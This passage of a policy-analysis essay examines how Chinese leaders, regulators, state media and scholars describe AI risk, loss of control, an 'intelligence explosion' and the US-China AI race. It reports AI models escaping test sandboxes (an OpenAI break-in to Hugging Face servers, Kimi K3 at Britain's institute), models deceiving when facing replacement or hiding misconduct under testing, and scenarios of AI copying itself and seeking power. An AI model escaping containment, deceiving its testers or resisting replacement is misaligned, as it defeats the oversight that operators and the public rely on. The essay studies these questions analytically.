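Staff at ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, had a different impression. In *Kimi and Xi*, the host, Jordan Schneider, argued that Chinese policy documents treat AI as a "normal technology", which a government should make cheap and spread widely. His colleague Aqib Zakaria thought this explained why Xi could call for AI to be both open and secure without seeing any tension. Governments have likewise wanted the internet to be both widely accessible and secure. Xi's opening remarks support this reading, since he placed AI in a line from the steam engine through electricity to the internet. That comparison also makes "epoch-making" a fair summary of his view, whoever chose the words in January. But he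 then asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", a question that did not arise with electricity.

Schneider thought the official view might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and that Beijing could change its mind quickly if confronted with a much more dangerous model. Irene Zhang, also of ChinaTalk, cautioned that such a speech sets a general direction without giving regulators instructions.

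### The record against the four premises

In these texts, Xi has not argued for or against the idea that a lead in AI compounds. Some of his statements bear on its premises more directly than others.

The premise Xi comes closest to affirming is that AI can do AI research. In April 2025 he wanted AI to speed up breakthroughs "in every field", which includes AI. But the same wording covers a chemist who uses software to screen molecules, and Xi gave no sign that he was thinking of AI developers. His statement is best read as affirming that AI can accelerate science, without mentioning AI research.

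In these statements, no top leader has said that each better AI model speeds up development of the next. Xi said in both January and July 2026 that the technology is advancing faster. He gave causes only in 2018, when he credited mobile internet, big data, supercomputing, sensor networks, neuroscience and other new theories and technologies, but did not mention AI contributing to its own progress. His July remark about speed and loss of control could reflect worry about an intelligence explosion, but it is equally consistent with expecting fast progress for ordinary reasons.

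Xi's silence on self-improvement in 2025 means little, because Xinhua's readout also left out large language models, even though ChatGPT had been out for more than two years and Chinese agencies were writing rules for such models. His silence in July 2026 is somewhat more informative. By then he was willing to talk publicly about thinking machines and loss of control, and Anthropic had published *When AI builds itself* the month before. But he still had political reasons to avoid the subject. His speech called for a "symphony of international cooperation", so he was unlikely to use it to discuss whether one country could get far ahead of the rest.

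Xi's most relevant remarks on bottlenecks are about chips. He treats advanced chips and basic software as things China lacks and must make for itself. A compute shortage could shrink or widen an American lead, depending on which country it slowed more. Xi has talked about China's shortage but not about what limits American labs.

The premise that rivals cannot copy the gain in time is the hardest to reconcile with Xi's policy. He tells officials to close the gap and asks for breakthroughs in basic research, which assumes that a country that is behind can catch up. In Shanghai he also encouraged open source, and open-weight models make it easier for others to catch up with whoever releases them. These positions do not amount to a denial of the premise, because a government that privately feared it could not catch up would still tell its officials to try. The 2025 call to gain an early advantage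 also implies that arriving late is a disadvantage.

In one passage of the July speech, Xi did describe a growing gap, between rich and poor countries' access to AI. He asked how AI could benefit everyone "when the divide keeps widening" and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". His remedies included 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres for developing regions. These might help countries that lack engineers and equipment, but they would do little about a gap that grew because the leading country's AI was improving itself.

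## Loss of control and "intelligence explosion" in official safety texts

Xi has asked that AI stay under human control, but he has not described how people might lose it. Chinese regulators and Party writers have been more specific. A guidance document that the Cyberspace Administration has overseen since September 2024 includes a scenario in which a future AI competes with people for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi* published a warning about 智能爆发, which can mean "intelligence explosion". Both texts concern loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

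### The Safety Governance Framework before and after the "leap"

The guidance document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issues under the Cyberspace Administration. The Framework has had a new edition every September. It lists principles, risks and recommended safeguards, and has less force than a law. AGORA, a catalogue of AI policies, records TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as applying mainly to private companies. According to Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily, the government drafted the 2025 edition with research organisations and leading companies. The Framework probably reflects the worries of engineers and scholars as well as officials, though the regulator had to accept the wording.

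Chinese diplomats had talked about losing control of AI before the Framework existed. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the world must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his speech. It also cites The Economist's account of a Central Committee meeting in July 2024, whose official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for a halt to work on superintelligence, and it gathered only encouraging statements. The memo is therefore good evidence that officials could use such language, but a poor guide to how often they did.

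The first edition of the Framework came out two months after that meeting. It contained China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control over AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The drafters did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and then compete with humans for control.

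Most of this resembles a familiar argument in Western safety research. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system with copies elsewhere survives when someone deletes one of them, so an AI might seek resources and copy itself without being told to. That argument doesn't depend on self-awareness, because a machine can pursue a goal without being aware of anything. Since the drafters included self-awareness, they may have had a looser picture in mind, in which a machine becomes self-aware and wants power.

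TC260 released the second edition on September 15, 2025. It kept the structure of the first but sorted risks more finely and introduced graded governance, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The loss-of-control passage now began with a jump in ability. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint (2026) translates this as "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that would enable AI to acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware. This is a stronger claim about how control might be lost than Reuters' paraphrase, in which the leap only comes before these things.

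Speed matters to Chinese regulators because their policy relies on monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which work best on dangers that grow slowly enough to notice. A model that became far more capable between two safety tests could pass the first and be beyond human control before the second. But neither Reuters nor the Journal reports a cause for the leap. It could come from a new training method, much more compute or AI taking over AI research, and only the last would be recursive self-improvement.

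The 2025 drafters also added a principle, which Reuters translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they see growing concern in the new edition, particularly about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The concern about open models is in tension with Xi's support for open source, because developers cannot take back a model's parameters once they release them.

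The most alarming official explanation of the Framework came in an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. According to the commentary, the new principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, including a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". Chinese regulators often publish such commentaries to explain new rules, and this one shows that the Cyberspace Administration was willing to let an expert mention human survival on its behalf. But the commentary imposes no duties, and "survival and development" is a stock phrase in Chinese official prose that can cover harms well short of extinction.

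### From future machines to present-day agents

The third edition came out on September 14, 2026. The Journal's article in Mint has one sentence on it, about AI's growing ability to act for people, operate in the physical world and deceive. The Journal did not report whether the passage about a leap was still there. The scenario in the 2025 edition began "in the future", but developers already have problems with agents and deception. Deception is especially difficult for regulators who rely on testing, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

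The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had already issued guidelines in May 2026 for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers have to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, step in, block it and recover from it. Users keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

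In that list, loss of control seems to mean an engineering fault, in which an agent does something its user never authorised. Chinese officials use the same word, 失控, for an agent that deletes the wrong files and for a machine that competes with humanity, so counting how often it appears would exaggerate official worry about a takeover. The two dangers are still related, because an agent that ignores its limits today is a mild version of the system the Framework describes.

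In an accident in July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their hacking ability. In August, according to Reuters, the Chinese model Kimi K3, made by Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Reuters adds that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

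The security services have written much less about AI escaping control. On September 13, the day before the third edition appeared, an official magazine carried an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that named six AI risks. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives the list:

- threats to political security, such as fabricated rumours
- more powerful cyberattacks
- leaks of secrets
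- foreign monopolies that unbalance technological development
- strain on the governance of society
- changes in warfare

In all six, people or states use AI or fail to keep up with it, and none involves AI acting against everyone. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke drew a similar conclusion from Beijing's reaction to American warnings that month. She argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is AI helping humans "tear society apart". Chen and TC260 differ partly because his ministry deals with spies and hostile foreigners, while TC260 writes for people who build AI systems.

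### *Qiushi* after the Hugging Face break-in

*Qiushi* also publishes shorter commentaries on its website, and their tone changed quickly in July 2026. On July 19, two days after Xi's speech in Shanghai, one commentary warned about biased algorithms, information bubbles and the abuse of data. None of these dangers requires an AI to do anything its operators did not intend. The writer argued that speed and stability go together, because stability without speed is stagnation and speed without stability is recklessness.

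OpenAI's account of the break-in shifted the discussion. On July 24 the same website published an article by Zhong Yan (2026) titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong compares the models to exam candidates who climb out of the hall and search the teacher's office for the answers. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that uses up the Earth without any malice, because its only goal is to make paper clips. Zhong argues that even a guarantee that an AI will never say anything unsafe is not enough, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to a path its designers never imagined.

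This account of loss of control is more careful than the 2024 Framework's, which described a self-aware machine, and it is close to the standard Western argument. Zhong presents both sides of the debate over how likely loss of control is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that more and more people regard the risk as real.

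But he does not conclude from the accident that China should slow down. He writes that China must certainly not refuse to develop or use AI, and should speed up governance as it does so. He blames the accident partly on American policy, which in his view leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. He also criticises the European Union's rules as so strict that they hold back innovation. He says leading companies should be prudent and fit guardrails, and agents should have clear permissions and leave records that investigators can trace.

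Two weeks later Meng Fanzhe, a commentator in the *People's Daily*, used the same accident to argue for Chinese open models. When Hugging Face's engineers analysed the attack, safety restrictions stopped several closed models from helping, so the engineers finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, which they ran on their own machines. Meng concluded that open models help to build stronger defences. He also mentioned that a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents was on the way. The forensic work supports his point about defence, but it has no bearing on whether an open model could escape control. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got round the British test environment that month.

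### The November article

*Qiushi* itself went further in an article published around November 16, 2026. Its central warning was that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

In English, "intelligence explosion" usually implies that AI is improving itself. But 爆发 is a common word for an eruption or an outbreak, and Chinese business writers use it for any boom. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers therefore take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could be sudden without AI causing it. The translation affects how much of the American theory the article accepts, but it makes little difference to the warning. An AI that became far more capable for any reason could be dangerous if its goals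 diverged from what people wanted.

Western researchers use the term "misalignment" for AI goals that diverge from human expectations. Rebecca Arcesati doubted in July that Chinese leaders shared this worry, and the *Qiushi* article is the best evidence so far that it has reached a senior Party publication. The article is also less ambiguous than the usual official word "controllable", since domestic chips and censorship would not solve the problem of an AI with its own goals.

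The article's weight depends on who wrote it. It evidently does not have Xi's personal authority, because jacquesthibs expects some readers to take it as merely the journal's own view, which nobody could do with one of Xi's speeches. If it speaks for the journal's editors, it would still carry more weight than the signed article on the website in July.

Matt Sheehan calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest yet in an outlet this authoritative. The commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website had already mentioned threats to human survival, and scholars had warned of them for years. But in November the warning appeared in a journal that officials throughout the Party read for guidance on the leadership's thinking. On Sheehan's reading, the Party's own theoretical writing now included an idea that had belonged to specialists.

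According to jacquesthibs, other readers may see only the journal's opinion, not a shift in policy. The timing could support either view. Three days after publication, Xi met Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and Trump then said they had agreed to work on "joint guardrails" for AI. Editors who knew of the talks might have wanted to prepare Party readers for them. But *Qiushi* normally comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month, so the date may be a coincidence.

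Later publications by officials and state writers give the cautious reading some support. On November 26, *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, ran a front-page article by Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that Fu warned of technology outpacing institutions and wanted officials to prepare for the worst. His examples were deepfakes, the manipulation of people's thinking and biased algorithms. He also proposed using AI to detect threats to national security.

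Four days later, the state-run *Global Times* mocked a New York Times opinion article that had predicted a Chinese "A.I. freak out". *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* dismissed the prediction as fiction and described public discussion in China as clear-eyed. On December 1 the *People's Daily* carried an article by Zhang Hongshi, the Party secretary and president of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang mentions "system loss of control" (系统失控) once, as a source of wider risks, and spends the rest of the article on audits, standards and legal liability. He quotes Xi's July speech but does not repeat *Qiushi*'s warning about an intelligence explosion or human survival.

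Provincial officials tend to pick up authoritative new phrases quickly, so Zhang's silence suggests that *Qiushi*'s wording had not become a formula that others had to repeat. But two weeks is a short time, and he may have written his article before *Qiushi* published its warning.

### A warning without a slowdown

The *Qiushi* article does not call for slower development, although an author who feared for human survival might have been expected to raise the question. The *People's Daily* (人民日报) had printed such an argument in January, when Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the newspaper that it would be better to slow down slightly and lay a firm foundation for safety than to rush for quick results. By November that position had become harder to take. In September, after American executives called for a slower pace, a Foreign Ministry spokesman described such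 appeals as "fearmongering", and a Chinese writer who proposed the same thing could have seemed to side with the executives.

Gao Wen gave the Politburo's lecture on AI in 2018 and now sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong, he said that development comes first and that fear alone should not lead to rules that hold AI back, according to the Russian news site SIA, which relied on TASS's account of a South China Morning Post report. He would restrict only systems that could exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. The *Qiushi* article describes a similar danger, but Gao treats it as a fault in particular systems and sees no reason to slow the whole field.

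His approach works if regulators can spot the dangerous systems in time. It fits the 2024 scenario better than the 2025 one, in which a sudden leap would leave little time between the first sign that a system was changing its goals and the point where nobody could restrain it. A regulator who took the possibility of such a leap seriously would have reason to limit training before any dangerous behaviour appeared. The May 2026 guidelines for agents concern how developers handle misbehaviour, which would do little against a system already far more capable than its overseers.

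### Sudden improvement, danger and national advantage

The official texts support three claims to very different degrees: that AI could suddenly improve itself, that this would be dangerous, and that it would give one country a lasting lead.

The evidence that these texts anticipate sudden advances in AI is much stronger than the evidence that they anticipate AI improving itself. The 2025 drafters expected that AI might leap ahead unexpectedly, but the closest thing to self-improvement that Reuters and the Journal report from their scenario is AI copying itself. Copying does not make a system more capable. A thousand copies of a model could do a thousand times as much AI research, which might lead to better models, but the drafters presented copying as part of a bid for power. The word 智能爆发 brings *Qiushi* closer to the American idea if its author meant it in the strict sense. If the author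 meant it more loosely, neither text depends on AI doing research on AI.

The drafters feared that AI would compete with humans for control, the regulator's chosen expert mentioned human survival, and the *Qiushi* author connected the threat to an intelligence explosion or burst. None of them gave a probability or a date, and the 2024 wording was only that such an outcome could not be ruled out. Officials consider the possibility serious enough to write down, but they may still think it remote.

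The loss-of-control passages do not claim that one country could gain a lasting lead. They describe a contest between AI and humanity, and a country that lost control of its AI would be unlikely to benefit from being ahead. An American who believes that leads compound can accept the same danger and conclude that the safest course is to build such AI first and keep control of it. No Chinese official text on loss of control publicly draws that conclusion. This is unsurprising for the Framework, since a standards committee advising developers has no reason to rank countries. *Qiushi* has more freedom to discuss rivalry, so the omission there is slightly more significant.

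Chen Yixin's warning about monopoly comes closest to describing a lasting lead. He accuses unnamed countries of using accumulated advantages in basic theory, model design and computing power to keep others behind, through trade blacklists, technology controls, industry standards and closed ecosystems. Fu Xiaoqiang similarly accuses some countries of exploiting technological superiority to contain their adversaries. In both accounts, the leader stays ahead by obstructing others. If Washington lifted its controls, the gap Chen describes should begin to close, but a lead that grew because American AI was improving itself could keep widening even with free trade in chips.

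## How Beijing describes the AI race and answers American calls to slow down

Chinese officials readily describe AI as a competition between great powers. Whether they think China is in a race depends on what "race" means, because people use the word for three different contests. In a rivalry over national strength, AI is one source of economic, scientific and military power, and a country that falls behind can recover later. In a contest to reach AGI first, coming second may be worth very little. In an arms race, each government builds weapons because the other is building them, and both may end up less safe.

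American officials tend to treat AGI, self-improving AI and the race with China as one subject. On September 13, 2026, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Around the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, which is close to the idea of a compounding lead.

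### Chen Yixin on great-power rivalry

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's essay on six AI risks, published that same week in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine, is also one of the fullest official accounts of the rivalry. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* quotes him calling AI the 主战场 ("main battlefield") of global technological competition and a new 赛道 ("racetrack") in the strategic rivalry among great powers, though business writers use 赛道 for any sector in which firms compete. English versions are milder. Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) translates both terms as "arena", while *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, has "a key area of global technological competition".

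Chen uses the image of a racetrack, but he is describing a rivalry over national strength. He wants China to treat AI as a strategic industry, mobilise resources across the whole country and concentrate on applications. He does not describe a point at which one side has won. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had made this explicit in January, telling a cybersecurity conference that the competition was a marathon with a blurred finish line and that the country that spread AI most efficiently would win it, according to *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026).

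The Chinese text, much of which the finance site JRJ carried, gives more detail on the six risks. On political security, Chen notes that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026 and warns that enemies can now produce rumours and fake video cheaply and in bulk. On cyberattacks, he says two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, began a phase in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and fights other AI. He blames leaks on foreign spies, Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products, and open-source agent tools that outsiders can hijack.

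The monopoly risk concerns American technology controls, and the social governance risk concerns laws that lag behind the technology. Chen writes that in war, whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI went from a supporting role to a key one.

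Chen's remedies, as Lianhe Zaobao lists them, include Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety, early warning, and more research on chips, software and basic theory, but not a slower pace. China is exposed to cyberattacks, technology controls and war partly because others are ahead, so for Chen catching up is a safety measure.

Chen does not warn that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest. A security minister who believed this might have been expected to say so, though he would also have had reason to keep such a fear out of a public magazine. Chen comes closest in his passage on cyberattacks, where a country with better models can do things that others cannot yet do. This is an advantage for whichever country is ahead at the time, and Chen does not claim that it grows.

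Chen goes further towards the idea of an arms race. In April he had written in *Qiushi* that military AI was becoming a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). But the phrase "arms race" seems to come from journalists. TechRadar put "new arms race" in its headline, and its article introduces the comparison with "in other words", which marks it as a paraphrase. The article's list of the risks Chen named leaves out war, the risk that best supports the label. Chen accepts that countries are competing over military AI but does not present China as a party to an arms race. State media prefer to accuse the United States of starting a new Cold War.

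### The replies to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Chen's essay appeared a day after Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", but it was not a reply. Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down, and Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, saw no sign that the timing was coordinated.

Amodei had predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies, and coordination among the companies, the United States and other democracies. He also wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. But he warned that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, and he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined the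 call for a slower pace that weekend.

The Foreign Ministry answered on Monday, September 14. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, as quoted in Xinhua's English-language report *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He asked all parties to promote open and inclusive development. His objection to "vicious" competition leaves room for the competition that Chen describes. In Xinhua's report, he criticises the way Americans talk about AI and about China, but neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace.

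State newspapers were blunter, as a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA shows. *China Daily* called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global". A *Global Times* editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the real aim was to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and a monopoly over regulation.

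The two papers gave several reasons for their suspicion. The strongest comes from Amodei's own text, which asks for restraint at the frontier and for continued chip controls on China, which is trying to reach it. The *Global Times* described this as a veiled call to contain China, though Amodei was fairly open about it. The two requests fit together from an American point of view, because the further behind Chinese labs are, the more American labs can slow down without losing their lead. Seen from Beijing, this means holding China back so that American labs can be cautious.

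China Daily was also right about the order of events, since American companies proposed the terms and other democracies came next. But Amodei did say China would have to take part eventually, and neither editorial addresses that in the parts Reuters quotes. The claim about motive is the hardest to support. Chinese editors could point out that the leading firms would benefit from rules they wrote, but those firms were offering to slow their own most profitable work.

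Other events that month made the suspicion more plausible. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training other models on their outputs. A Chinese reader would have seen the accusation, the request for chip controls and the call to slow down within about a week.

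The *Global Times* accepted part of Amodei's case. It treated the danger as real and argued that shutting China out would raise "risks of loss of control". Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over how to frame and rank them. Two weeks earlier Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, had asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that get round test environments and attack outside systems.

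According to *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), Chinese company bosses and political leaders said much less than their American and European counterparts. Beijing has slowed companies down before. In 2023, Chinese firms delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules for generative AI, and several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. This held back the release of products, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the development of the models themselves.

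### Who gains from a slowdown

Whether a slowdown is a trap depends on whom it binds and what would have happened without it. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead and both countries' labs normally move at the same speed. If only the Americans drop to half speed, Chinese labs catch up in two years. If both sides drop to half speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but Chinese labs need 24 months instead of 12 to reach the current American level. If both stop, the gap stays the same until they resume. If chip controls slow Chinese labs more than the agreement slows American ones, the gap widens.

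A freeze favours the leader if the follower would otherwise have caught up. But if leads compound, American labs would pull further ahead every month without an agreement, so a freeze that both sides obeyed would benefit China, even if it fixed the gap at 12 months.

The editorials show distrust of the Americans more clearly than they show any belief about whether AI leads compound. Their opposition to a freeze could suggest that Beijing doubts the compounding argument, since a government that expected to fall further behind should want one. But they object mainly to the terms. The *Global Times* complains about technological barriers and exclusion, and neither paper, at least in what Reuters quotes, considers a freeze that would bind both sides equally. A Chinese official who accepted every premise of the American argument could still reject Amodei's proposal, either because the chip controls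 would continue or because American labs might secretly keep using their best models for research.

After his September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He said "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China by at least a year and perhaps by two. It is not clear whether he meant Beijing or the Americans who were asking for restraint. Trump took a slowdown to mean limits on American labs and expected the United States to lose its lead, while the *Global Times* took it to mean limits on Chinese labs and expected it to protect that lead.

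### Two accounts of one dialogue

The two governments agreed to talk about AI accidents despite their distrust over the pace of AI. Xi and Trump agreed at their Beijing meeting in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). At the September summit, the two sides set a date for the dialogue and agreed to use it also to warn each other of serious incidents.

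ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and China's State Council to "AI". Both describe a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with a channel for "SI incidents" and the next exchange by November. The State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with a channel for "AI incidents" and the next exchange in November.

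In the American text, "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, which he prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A reader who saw only the White House's version could easily take the term in its usual sense and conclude that Beijing had agreed to discuss machines beyond human ability, a conclusion the Chinese version does not support.

*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. But the State Council document announcing the agreement uses "AI" throughout the passage. Xi may have been polite about Trump's preference in private, or the White House may have made too much of a courtesy.

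The leaders also gave different impressions of what they wanted from the talks. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not say this in his public remarks at the White House. He said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, as he had in Shanghai in July. A government can want both human control and no new limits, but Trump's summary of China's position left out human control.

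Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Such a channel suits governments that expect accidents and misunderstandings, but it would do nothing about a lead that kept growing because AI was improving itself. Neither government offered to limit how fast its labs could develop AI.

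### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences.

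Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

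Xinhua reported that Xi called for "human control" of all AI, while Bessent described an agreement that covers only the armed forces. If Bessent is right, the two leaders made a promise about military AI that Xinhua's sentence does not mention. If he was loosely restating Xi's general phrase, there may be no military commitment at all. Even on Bessent's account, "major" is undefined, so each side could decide for itself which actions the promise covers.

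The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Washington had not yet published its own readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said the two sides would work on "joint guardrails". Yet he told the other APEC leaders the same day that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Guardrails between two governments need not be "globalist", but Beijing could not have learned from these statements how much restraint Trump would accept.

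Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi's unusually warm welcome for Trump was meant to stop a "spiral" of further controls.

The suspicion that had greeted Amodei's essay persisted at the end of the month. Replying to the New York Times article about a coming Chinese panic over AI, the Global Times warned that Washington hawks could use the American debate about AI's dangers to push for tighter limits on chip exports. It concluded that China should work harder to develop its own semiconductors and AI.

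## What state think tanks and university scholars say about AGI and superintelligence

Chinese scholars write about superintelligence more freely than ministers do, and they disagree. Some consider it dangerous enough to justify slowing down, others think talk of an AI race misleads governments, and a few expect AGI to differ fundamentally from everything before it. Nearly all of them work at public universities or state academies, but none speaks for the leadership.

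### Zeng Yi's case for caution

Zeng Yi has made the fullest case for caution. He told the People's Daily in January 2026 that it would be better to slow down slightly. He works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. He also helps lead CnAISDA, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute.

In the People's Daily interview, Zeng explained why so many scientists and public figures had signed a call to halt work on superintelligence. He defined AGI as an information-processing tool that generalises well and approaches or matches human intelligence. Superintelligence, he said, would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people could not follow. People hope it would be "super-altruistic", he said, but it might be "super-malevolent".

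Zeng's evidence came from existing models. He said researchers had found that leading language models resorted to deception when they faced replacement, and hid misconduct when they realised they were being tested. If AGI already behaves this way, he asked, what should people expect of superintelligence? He was using 通用人工智能 (AGI) for today's chatbots, moments after defining it as something close to human intelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which printed English excerpts in February under the headline "Better slow than sorry", included the warning but left out both findings.

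The argument is close to the standard Western one. A superintelligence's goals might differ slightly from human values, and its abilities would turn that small difference into a catastrophe. Developers now shape models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He didn't explain why, but his description suggests it is because people cannot reliably rate answers they do not understand.

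His remedy is less convincing. He would like a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, because rules that people impose on it may not hold. But a machine that forms its own morals might form bad ones, and people who could not follow its thinking would struggle to notice.

Zeng did not discuss self-improving AI. His argument holds whether or not a lead compounds, because the danger he describes comes from how capable a machine is, however it got there. He accepted that one country might build the first superintelligence without help from others, but he thought no country could make it safe for everyone on its own. An American who wants to build it first in order to keep it safe would have to show that he was wrong about that.

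Zeng has held these views for years, so the newspaper must have known roughly what he would say. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He has also written a paper with Guan and other colleagues on red lines that would constrain advanced AI and the people who build it.

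### A red line on self-improvement

Other Chinese scientists have addressed self-improvement directly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Ya-qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, started the series in October 2023 with two prominent Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

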